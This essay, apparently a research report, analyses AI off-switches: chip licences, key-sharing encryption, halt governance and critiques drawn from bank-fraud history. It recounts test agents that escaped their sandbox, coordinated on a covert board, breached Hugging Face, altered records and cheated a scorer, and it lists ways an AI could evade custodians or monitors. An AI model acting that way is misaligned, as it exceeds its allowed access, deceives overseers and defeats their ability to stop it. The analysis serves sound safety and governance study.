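Against states, Ansari recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, on the model of international nuclear inspections. CNAS proposes such chips as an intermediate stage, because they are easier to build than chips nobody can tamper with. But evidence of tampering doesn't stop a government from running the chips. Other governments can use it to detect cheating if they have inspectors on the ground, but they still have to decide how to respond.

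*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) extends the idea to treaties. Its proposed chips would carry an extra processor that produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Governments could also share control of the licences. If five of nine governments had to sign each licence, any five could stop the chips by refusing. The same arithmetic applies to custodians destroying shares of a key, but refusing is much milder because a government that changes its mind can sign again the next day.

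### A halt to AI development

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute define an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The term covers much more than a lock. They want a halt because they believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Since most governments don't agree, Barnett and Scher ask them only to prepare the ability to impose one. They argue that a government more worried about terrorists than about extinction would need much the same tools.

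Chips are the most convenient thing for such a system to control. Training an advanced AI takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide and easy to count, and only a few companies can make them. Chip licences could therefore be part of an Off Switch, alongside inspections, treaties and a chain of command. Barnett and Scher imagine using it at several levels, from shutting down one rogue system to a global moratorium.

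Barnett and Scher leave open who would hold the off-switch, mentioning the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates. They also ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power, and how many false alarms would be acceptable, given that an authority that waits too long may not get another chance. Someone might seize the switch to gain power illegitimately, or a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, might use it to shut off other AIs. Barnett and Scher think a treaty with the same rules for every country would be harder to abuse than control by one government, but they consider getting governments to agree the hardest step.

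They also ask how far AI could spread before an Off Switch became useless. One test they suggest is whether the world could still impose a halt if a developer released a model's weights. Another is whether the model would speed up AI research fivefold.

Chips may also become a weaker point of control. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Such models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest ones. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, and China is investing heavily in making its own. Ansari estimates that developing and deploying chip locks could take about as long as a few countries will still control the chip supply. If so, the locks might become common just as states gain other ways to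 get chips.

### Whether the switch is itself a target

Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in off-switches. In summer 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over its H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's allegation that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown function. Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a denial, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

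Reber's post for Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argues that nobody should build such a switch. Nvidia chips run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, and Reber says a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while preserving government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Reber adds that the government's access undermined users' trust. He likens a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

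CNAS had already replied to part of this in 2024. It argued that licensing requires neither secret monitoring nor an insecure way in, and that governments should apply it mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which would spare much of the equipment on Reber's list. A later CNAS paper (2024) noted that designs can be good or bad, and cited the security module in Apple's phones and laptops as a good one. The module keeps out illegitimate software, deters thieves and protects the customer's privacy.

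Hackers could also do less harm with Petrie's design than Reber suggests, because no message can switch a chip off. Someone who breaks into the network could delay new licences, but Petrie would make each licence last for days to give owners time to restore the connection or carry the numbers to the authority on a storage device. Someone who steals the signing key could unlock smuggled chips, which would defeat the lock but not harm a hospital.

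In the worst case, an attacker destroys every copy of the signing key, and the chips that depend on it stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup gives attackers another copy to steal. Reber's warning about a single point of failure is therefore fair for the licensing authority, even though the locks on the chips are spread over thousands of circuits.

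His comparison with the car dealer is harder to answer, because a licence is meant to let someone else stop a machine its owner has paid for. A government that buys American chips for its banks and its army has reason to object even if no hacker ever gets in. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote shutdown, ahead of any technical problem. Several countries could share the authority to shut chips down, but nobody has worked out in detail how. China's complaint shows that buyers may object even when they only suspect a switch. Buyers who refuse locked chips will look for other suppliers, and Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival country's own chip industry.

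### Chip-security law in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring exporters to track advanced chips, a more modest aim than being able to turn them off. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but had not passed this one as of 4 December.

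The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, is closest to what Petrie and CNAS propose. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips abroad, so officials can tell whether someone has diverted them.

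The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March allows several methods that need not be in the chip, including periodic on-site audits. It gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who quotes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

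The bill's strictest method is for chips to signal their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

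One way to locate a chip is to time its answer to a cryptographic challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server, while a slow one could come from anywhere. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the software covers 100,000 chips and cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Checks that accurate can show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

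Tracking also misses people who rent chips. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips may be in the locations listed on their export papers. A simple operating licence would have the same weakness, because it approves a chip without identifying its user. The AI Overwatch Act covers remote access separately. Nvidia has said it will apply new Commerce Department remote-access rules worldwide (Dylan Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

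### A dangerous AI on a licensed chip

Chip locks work best against people who have the hardware but not permission to use it, such as smugglers, thieves, and rival developers who buy from them. They would also make it harder for a state that depends on imported chips to break an agreement secretly. They don't protect the weights, so a thief with licensed chips could run a stolen AI unless Hedderich's encryption protected it.

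An AI that turns dangerous in its operator's own data centre differs from a state or a thief because it already runs on licensed chips. The blocks would keep accepting valid licences whatever the AI did, since they check only that the authority has approved the chip.

The authority could still stop such an AI by withholding the next licences. The AI could not forge them, and the authority would not need to know where the chips were, but this would not stop copies on hardware without locks. The chips would also keep running until they had used up their allowance, which could take days if licences last as long as Petrie suggests. Shorter licences would stop the AI sooner, but every network fault would then cause an outage. Withholding licences would also halt all other work on the same chips. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular weights, which would let the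 authority stop one model without stopping the others, but the blocks would then have to verify what the chip is running as well as count operations.

Someone would probably have to act for this kind of switch to stop the AI, even though it is designed to work when nobody does. Petrie's 36 trillion licences over five years come to about 20 billion a day, or 230,000 a second. Only software could sign them that quickly, presumably by approving every request from a chip on an authorised list. It would then keep signing licences until a person who knew something was wrong took the AI's chips off the list.

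## The case that the switch is not the weak part

Most of these designs rely on people to notice that the AI has become dangerous and then act. Critics of cryptographic off-switches expect these human steps to fail while the cryptography holds, so they see little point in making it stronger. Their best precedent is the cash machine, which banks began protecting with cryptography in the 1970s.

### How thieves robbed cash machines

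In 1992 hundreds of British bank customers went to the High Court over withdrawals they said they had never made. The banks maintained that their systems did not make mistakes, so the customers had to be lying, confused or the victims of theft by relatives. The customers' side hired Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had designed cryptographic equipment for the financial industry. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports what he learned from interviewing former bank employees and criminals, analysing the customers' statements and searching the literature.

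The designers of cash machines took their threat model from the military. They assumed that criminals would have the skills of a government codebreaking agency, and they concentrated on keeping the PIN secret. A typical bank calculated each PIN by encrypting the customer's account number with a single secret key, so anyone with that key could forge a card for any account. The designers wanted to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two bank employees conspired.

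The thefts Anderson found were cruder. A bank clerk issued an extra card for the account of a housewife in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank didn't believe her, and it discovered the thief only because he confessed. Two men stood in cash-machine queues, watched people type their PINs, picked up the receipts they dropped and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. Another bank had kept thefts down by requiring two employees to jointly handle unissued cards and PINs, until a protégé of the deputy managing director abolished the rule to cut costs. Losses rose tenfold, and the managers affected kept quiet to protect their careers.

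In a 1994 version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson reported that only two of the hundreds of documented failures involved technically skilled attacks. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. The three main causes of disputed withdrawals were program bugs, theft of cards from the post, and theft by bank staff.

Many banks never installed the recommended protection, a security module that keeps the secret keys away from a bank's own programmers. Anderson describes it as basically a PC in a safe. At least 1,000 American banks in the Visa and Mastercard networks processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of these processing centres had installed the modules. Banks that had them often ignored them. A module could give a warning that somebody was experimenting with it, but few banks had written the software to pass the warning on.

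The banks' experience with split keys bears directly on Hedderich's custodians. Each cash machine had a key in two printed parts, which two officials were supposed to type in separately, but branch managers happily gave both parts to the maintenance engineer. They disliked standing around while he worked, and many of the older ones thought using a keyboard was beneath them.

Anderson's sample is not neutral, because he was working for one side in a lawsuit and many of his cases began with customers who noticed that money was missing. He could have missed a skilled thief who stole quietly from the banks themselves. But a senior scientist from the US National Security Agency, who had access to secret records, heard some of his results at a Cambridge workshop in April 1993 and also said that most failures come from implementation details.

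### Whether the finding still holds

Between 2003 and 2005, British banks introduced cards with chips, which are much harder to forge than magnetic strips. The banks hoped fraud would fall, but at first it rose. Thieves bought goods online and by phone with stolen card details, and they used forged magnetic strips in countries that still accepted them. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) compares the introduction of the new cards to bulldozing a floodplain, because the fraud moved into new channels.

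Two decades later, forgery accounts for a tiny share of fraud losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses from counterfeit cards at £4.7 million in 2025 and attributes their long decline to chips. Purchases with stolen card details cost £423.5 million. Criminals took another £576.4 million by tricking account holders into sending the money themselves, 19% more than the year before. Banks have added one-time passcodes to online purchases, but criminals now talk customers into reading them out.

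The chips may still have been worth the money. Card fraud as a share of spending fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025, although chips were only one of many defences. They closed one route and left thieves with others that were slower or less profitable per victim. The average loss on a fraudulent remote purchase fell from £300 to £132 over the same period.

Research on software also supports Anderson. *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (Hazhirpasand, 2021) cites a finding that 83% of cryptographic bugs came from programmers misusing cryptographic libraries and 17% from the libraries themselves. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) examined 312 vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries and found that complexity is more dangerous in cryptographic software than in other software. An AI that runs entirely under homomorphic encryption, with obfuscated programs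 handling the keys, would be among the most complex cryptographic systems ever built.

### The argument over Hedderich's switch

One reader of *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* argued that a power switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job as Hedderich's encryption. The reader then listed ways for an AI to escape, including these:

- It could persuade one person to share its source code with people who won't bother to encrypt it.
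- It could persuade a rival company to steal the code.
- It could threaten a quorum of custodians, along with the power company and the owner of the server room.
- It could convince everyone that it is wonderfully helpful until people use it to run the world, and then do whatever it wants.

Hedderich's best reply is that stolen weights stay unreadable without the key, whereas a power switch has no effect on a copy that is already outside the building.

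The reply covers the weights better than the source code, which is what the critic mentioned. If a developer passes the training program and methods to a rival, the rival can train a similar AI without encryption. That would still require data, chips and months of work, so the encryption makes a leak less useful but doesn't make it harmless.

Hedderich relied on the custodians' anonymity to protect them from threats, and argued that the AI would first have to break the encryption or manipulate people covertly. Anonymity should help against human criminals, but it helps less against the AI, because the custodians read the AI's answers, and it can address a threat or a promise to whoever is reading.

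A second critic objected mainly to this exposure. To notice when something goes wrong, people have to see the AI's output unencrypted, and they are then easier to attack than the encryption. The critic added that people had dismissed worries about language models because the models were not agents, then promptly connected them to tools that let them act. Hedderich accepted that the scheme doesn't solve this.

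On the last item, an AI that everyone comes to trust, Hedderich conceded that the scheme does not directly address harmful behaviour that nobody detects. But he described the danger as the theft of enough shares to rebuild the key. An AI that people trust to run the world does not need to steal the key, because the custodians will keep using it for the AI.

A power switch may even resist persuasion better. If nine people each have a key that cuts the power, the AI has to win over all nine to stay on. Under Hedderich's design with a quorum of 5 of 9, it needs only five custodians to keep their shares and go on answering requests. Hedderich objected that a physical quorum would be slower and create a bigger bottleneck, but the key holders have nothing to do until there is an emergency, while Hedderich's custodians have to take part in every question and answer.

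In another post, Hedderich suggested an extreme defense against persuasion, in which every person on the planet holds a share of the key and destroying any one share kills the AI. The AI would then have to keep everyone happy. But using the key would require every share, so everyone on the planet would have to approve each question. The first person to lose a share would also end the experiment, as one trustee did to the cryptologists' election in 2025.

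Hedderich replied to the complaint about hardware and software flaws that bugs limit any scheme for controlling an AI. That is true, but some schemes are more prone to bugs than others. A power switch has very few parts that can go wrong, while research on cryptographic libraries suggests that complicated encryption has many.

As the critics argue, the encryption therefore adds little to the owners' ability to turn off their own AI. But they are wrong that a power switch does nearly the same job, because a stolen copy would still be usable after the owners cut the power.

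*FHE can't save us*, a later critique of encrypted AI, doubts that companies would install the encryption. Even if breakthroughs cut the overhead to a factor of ten, a company would need ten times its current computing budget to build the same AI. American banks did not buy security modules that cost far less. The critique also warns that a working system would give whoever controls the keys dangerous power over whether and when a very capable AI is released.

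### Stopping a component and stopping a process

Some of the routes on the critic's list would work even if the custodians did their job. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that switching off a computer is a practical safeguard in many settings. But they point out that it works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

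They then distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. Suppose an AI orders medicines for a group of hospitals and has been running down stocks of an important drug because of an error in its goals. The custodians destroy the key and the AI stops at once. The shortage continues, because the suppliers have already cancelled their production runs, their software has given the factory time to other customers, and the hospitals have thrown out the old ordering system.

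Encryption can't prevent this, because a supplier has to be able to read an order to fill it. Once Hedderich's custodians have decrypted an answer, destroying the key has no effect on it or on anything people have done because of it. A chip that stops working without a licence has the same limit.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the ability to intervene into six factors. People need to be able to observe what the AI is doing, locate the harmful process, and isolate the parts involved, and they need the authority to act. The other two factors are how much important services depend on the system and whether there is an independent fallback. They don't offer a way to measure or weigh these factors, so the list can't be used to estimate how much a better switch would reduce the danger. A switch mainly helps with isolating the parts involved. AI companies already have difficulty with observation.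 Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed many of the simulated attacks in the company's own tests.

Some safeguards don't require anyone to observe a problem first. Sienicki and Sienicki mention automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns, which can act on a warning sign before people understand its cause. In the hospital example, a limit on how far stocks could fall would have worked better than any key.

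### Where the comparison with bank fraud breaks down

The thieves Anderson describes were slow to find weaknesses. One large British bank wrote the encrypted PIN on each card's magnetic strip, and criminals took fifteen years to work out that they could change the account number on their own card and empty someone else's account with their own PIN. In many countries, organised crime ignored cash machines for years, and losses jumped when it took an interest. Thieves do adapt, as they later did to chip cards, but over years and through many separate gangs, whereas a capable AI might examine every part of a system in days.

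Thieves left the cryptography alone partly because they had easier options, and an AI might do the same, so speed alone doesn't undermine the critics. In 1993 Anderson cited an estimate that finding a key that protected PINs sent between banks would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time. A gang could have afforded that, but neither of the two skilled attacks in his 1994 count worked that way. In 2007 he went on television to demonstrate an attack on chip cards that he considered almost unstoppable. By 2015 it seemed that no criminal had used it, because forging magnetic strips was still easy.

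The comparison is weaker where AI makes the mathematics easier to attack. The flaws that Claude first found in cryptographic libraries were programmers' mistakes, as Anderson would have expected, but Anthropic says it has since found flaws in the algorithms themselves, including HAWK. According to *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Anthropic said its November results don't threaten widely used encryption but lower long-term confidence in structured lattices. So a designer can't assume that an AI won't attack the encryption just because human thieves didn't.

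Many of the weaknesses AI finds are still in what is built on the mathematics rather than in the mathematics itself. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents look for weaknesses in published cryptographic designs and then reviewed the results. Eight designs failed to provide the security claimed for them. In each case, the flaw was in how the design used the hard problem that was supposed to make it secure. One ciphertext, for example, revealed information that the scheme should have hidden. These design errors are closer to the mathematics than a clerk with a spare card is, but an attacker could exploit them without solving the hard problem.

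Bank fraud also had victims whose complaints Anderson could collect, even though the banks had ignored them. An AI that makes money for its operator may do harm that neither the AI nor the operator has any reason to report. Anderson's 1998 study of tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, is a closer match to this case. Procedural tricks accounted for 68% of drivers' offences and 71% of operators' offences. Drivers and employers typically colluded in these tricks, so the people best placed to catch the cheating were profiting from it.

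Anderson advised designers to study what was likely to go wrong instead of what could go wrong. Banks can do that because fraud happens every day and a single theft rarely ruins them, so they can change a procedure and see whether losses fall. Nobody has a comparable record for shutting down a dangerous AI, and the first serious failure could be irreversible. A rare break in the encryption might then matter more than many harmless mistakes by the people holding the keys. The cash-machine figures are good evidence that people will mishandle keys and ignore warnings, but much weaker evidence that the cryptography can safely get less attention.

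## Whether harm comes before anyone acts

A bank can catch a dishonest clerk months after the first theft and still survive. An AI off-switch has a deadline, because it helps only if the AI stops before it has done irreversible harm. People have to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the AI, and then carry out the decision. Counting from the moment the AI begins to do something dangerous, a shutdown prevents the harm only if

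time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time to irreversible harm.

Cryptography shortens only the time it takes to carry out a decision to shut down an AI. A key that nobody can recover, or a licence that nobody can forge, makes it harder for the AI to resist a shutdown, but doesn't help the operator recognise when one is needed. The exception is a gate that checks every command before it runs, because it works without anyone first noticing a problem.

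Some cryptographic designs would make a shutdown slower. Petrie's chips could run for days on licences they already had, and Hedderich's key would not be gone until enough custodians had heard about the emergency. Encryption could also make problems harder to notice. AI companies increasingly monitor their models by reading the reasoning the models write as they work, but under Hedderich's scheme nobody could read that reasoning until a quorum decrypted it.

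### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access, and had left off the safeguards that protect its public products. OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble back to May.

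On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet for its task and tried to get online to fetch them, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on an internal service asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. Others found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI had never intended. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using advice from the board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission.

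On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The service crashed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. Responders then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders handling the outage did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

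The agents took their first secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. By Monday 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Several of the company's security tools detected signs of the intrusion, but nobody connected them while it was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The security team ended the intrusion that Monday by cutting off network access.

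OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, and said it did not know which model the system used. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network, and the investigation found Hugging Face credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them on 20 July, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

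The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not undo the copying of its code. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the next breach might hit a bank or a hospital, where a week's delay could do far more damage.

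### What an instant switch would have changed

The agents took the first secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, so the harm to Hugging Face took about 2 days and 10 hours. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came at 12:03 on 19 July, 8 days and 7 hours after the first theft. Even an instant off-switch that no AI could resist would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended almost six days before the alert.

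OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, two weeks before the first theft. Its staff noticed the activity, identified the test behind it and had plenty of time to stop it. They decided not to, so a better off-switch would have gone unused too.

On 5 July the staff acted in time, but they took down only the damaged service and restarted the tests two days later. They had repaired the weakness that the agents exploited but didn't understand that the agents were working together to find others. A shutdown lasts only until someone turns the AI back on, so the operator also has to work out what went wrong first.

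The events of 19 July come closest to a case where a faster switch would have mattered. The alert came at 12:03, and at 14:43 agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, almost three hours too late for even an instant switch to protect the secrets. If they had decided to stop the runs when the alert came, they would have had 2 hours and 40 minutes to do it by ordinary means before the agents read the secrets.

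Carrying out the full shutdown took much longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent. If every version had needed a licence or key that OpenAI controlled, withholding it could have stopped the forgotten version without anyone having to find it.

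Cryptography might also have mattered if the agents had resisted the shutdown. By the afternoon of 19 July they had administrator access to part of the computing system that ran the tests. Responders still stopped the runs with ordinary tools. An AI with the same access and a reason to keep running might have blocked those tools. A tamper-resistant switch would then have been valuable, if somebody had decided to use it.

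### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how its staff notice and respond to problems. Its monitoring system reads agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The pause that follows is not automatic, though the company is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the alert.

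In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The main improvement is that staff now have to pause it unless they can show that the alarm is false.

Pausing the tests within an hour of the alert would have been quick enough in July. According to Willison's timeline, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from a first foothold on one Hugging Face server to administrator control of several groups of servers. If staff had taken the full hour to respond to the alert on 19 July, they would still have paused the tests 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

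OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents described what they were doing in plain words and the company had not been running these monitors on the tests. But OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour. Finding a known intrusion in old records is easier than finding a new kind while it happens. A day's warning is also much less than the two weeks the June alert gave, so the new rule on pausing may do more good than the earlier alarm.

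Preventing harm still depends on the monitor raising the alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't predict how often monitoring fails in ordinary use. But if the monitor never catches an attack, the time to notice has no limit, and shortening the other two times can't make up for it.

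An AI may also be able to interfere with the monitoring that alerts operators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that the secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Tamper resistance may be more useful in the monitors than in the switch.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A stock-market accident in 2012 shows how a shutdown can come too late even when nothing resists it. Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old, defective program that no longer tracked whether it had finished filling an order.

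Between 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders without stopping. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes to fill 212 customer orders.

Senior staff saw huge positions building up as soon as the market opened. They had the authority and good reason to disconnect the system, but they tried to find the fault while it went on trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those as well. The SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

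Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The program could not persuade anyone, hide from them or copy itself elsewhere. The staff had full access to the switch and were willing to use it. They noticed the problem quickly but lost the money while deciding what to do. OpenAI's rule would have been too slow for Knight, because its two half-hours add up to more time than the whole accident took. An operator has to base the time allowed for a decision on how quickly the particular system can do harm.

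### Whether there will be warnings

How much time people have to switch off a dangerous AI depends partly on how it behaves before it does serious harm. Some researchers expect a sufficiently capable AI to hide its intentions. If it wants something its operators would prevent, and knows they can switch it off, its best strategy is to behave well until they no longer can. In that case, the first clear sign of trouble would come when almost no time is left, and operators would have had no smaller incidents to practise on. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

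Others expect AI systems to fail visibly first, which would let their makers learn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI argues that this supports releasing AI in stages. It published the article on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

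The Hugging Face incident mostly supports the second view, because the agents left traces for two months before the breach. They crashed the service they were using, and an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages.

The agents tried to hide some of what they were doing. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood concluded the agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers by cheating, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. The agents also altered records of their actions. They were deceptive in order to get a better score, and investigators could read about it in their reasoning, so this is weaker evidence for an AI that behaves well for months while it waits for a chance to misbehave. But it shows that current models will conceal their actions when they expect a penalty.

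Known incidents can't settle the matter, because they include only failures that somebody noticed, not those an AI successfully hid. When developers correct the failures they see, the ones that remain may also be harder to see. Today's models are still more likely to fail visibly, but operators can't rely on that as models become more capable.

Visible failures also help only if people draw a broad enough lesson from them. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data by mistake. It changed that one system but did not consider whether others could send faulty orders too. OpenAI's response in early July was similarly narrow: it repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests on 7 July. After the breach, it went further and paused one kind of training on its latest models. Its largest planned run of that kind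 was still on hold in late August.

### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

An automated system can stop the AI as soon as a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

The Knight case shows how much this could save. The account in which Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion by the end, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had one for some of another trading group's strategies.

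Trading suits an automatic stop because a computer can measure the size of a position exactly. Deception by an AI is much harder to measure, but some warning signs are as clear as a trading limit. OpenAI intended many of the agents' training tasks to run without internet access, so any connection from one of those tasks was a sign that something had gone wrong. A rule that stopped such a run at its first unauthorised connection could have taken effect on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, without anyone needing to know what the agents were planning.

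The drawback is false alarms. A simple way to weigh them is to let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose pausing a test wastes $10,000 of computing and a break-in would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being genuine. By that standard, the June decision was a poor one, since the staff already knew the agents were doing something nobody had intended, and a pause would have cost little.

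The formula is less useful for the worst harms. If H is the end of civilisation, almost any alarm justifies stopping, and an operator who followed the rule strictly could hardly run the AI. The formula also includes only the direct cost of each stop, and omits the effect of repeated false alarms on staff, who may start to ignore real alarms or raise the limits until the alarm rarely goes off.

Some figures from OpenAI suggest that false alarms may be manageable. IT Brief UK describes a monitoring system that the company used on its internal coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations, or seven a day, set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests of the system. None outside tests reached the highest level. Few people would notice if each moderate alert automatically stopped a single agent, but if each one halted all the company's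 research for an hour, the company would lose about seven hours of research a day.

An automatic stop should therefore be as narrow as the danger allows, with broader stops reserved for rarer and more serious alarms. A stop set to act only at the highest level would not have disrupted OpenAI's work in those five months, but it is unclear from the figures whether it would have caught a real emergency. Monitoring also uses compute, and OpenAI puts the overhead of its new system at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

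Cryptography could make an automatic stop harder to defeat. The software that signs chip licences, for example, could refuse to renew them once a monitor raised an alarm. But if a three-day licence had been issued just before the first theft, the agents could have finished at Hugging Face before their chips stopped. A ten-minute licence would have left them little time, though it would also have caused more frequent outages.

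## Whether the people who hold the switch can be talked out of using it

An automatic stop responds only to signs that somebody thought of in advance. The people who hold the switch must judge every other case, and a dangerous AI could escape being shut down in four ways. It might give them honest reasons to leave it running. It might deceive them about what is happening. It might threaten or bribe them. Or they might become attached to it, even if it never tries to persuade them.

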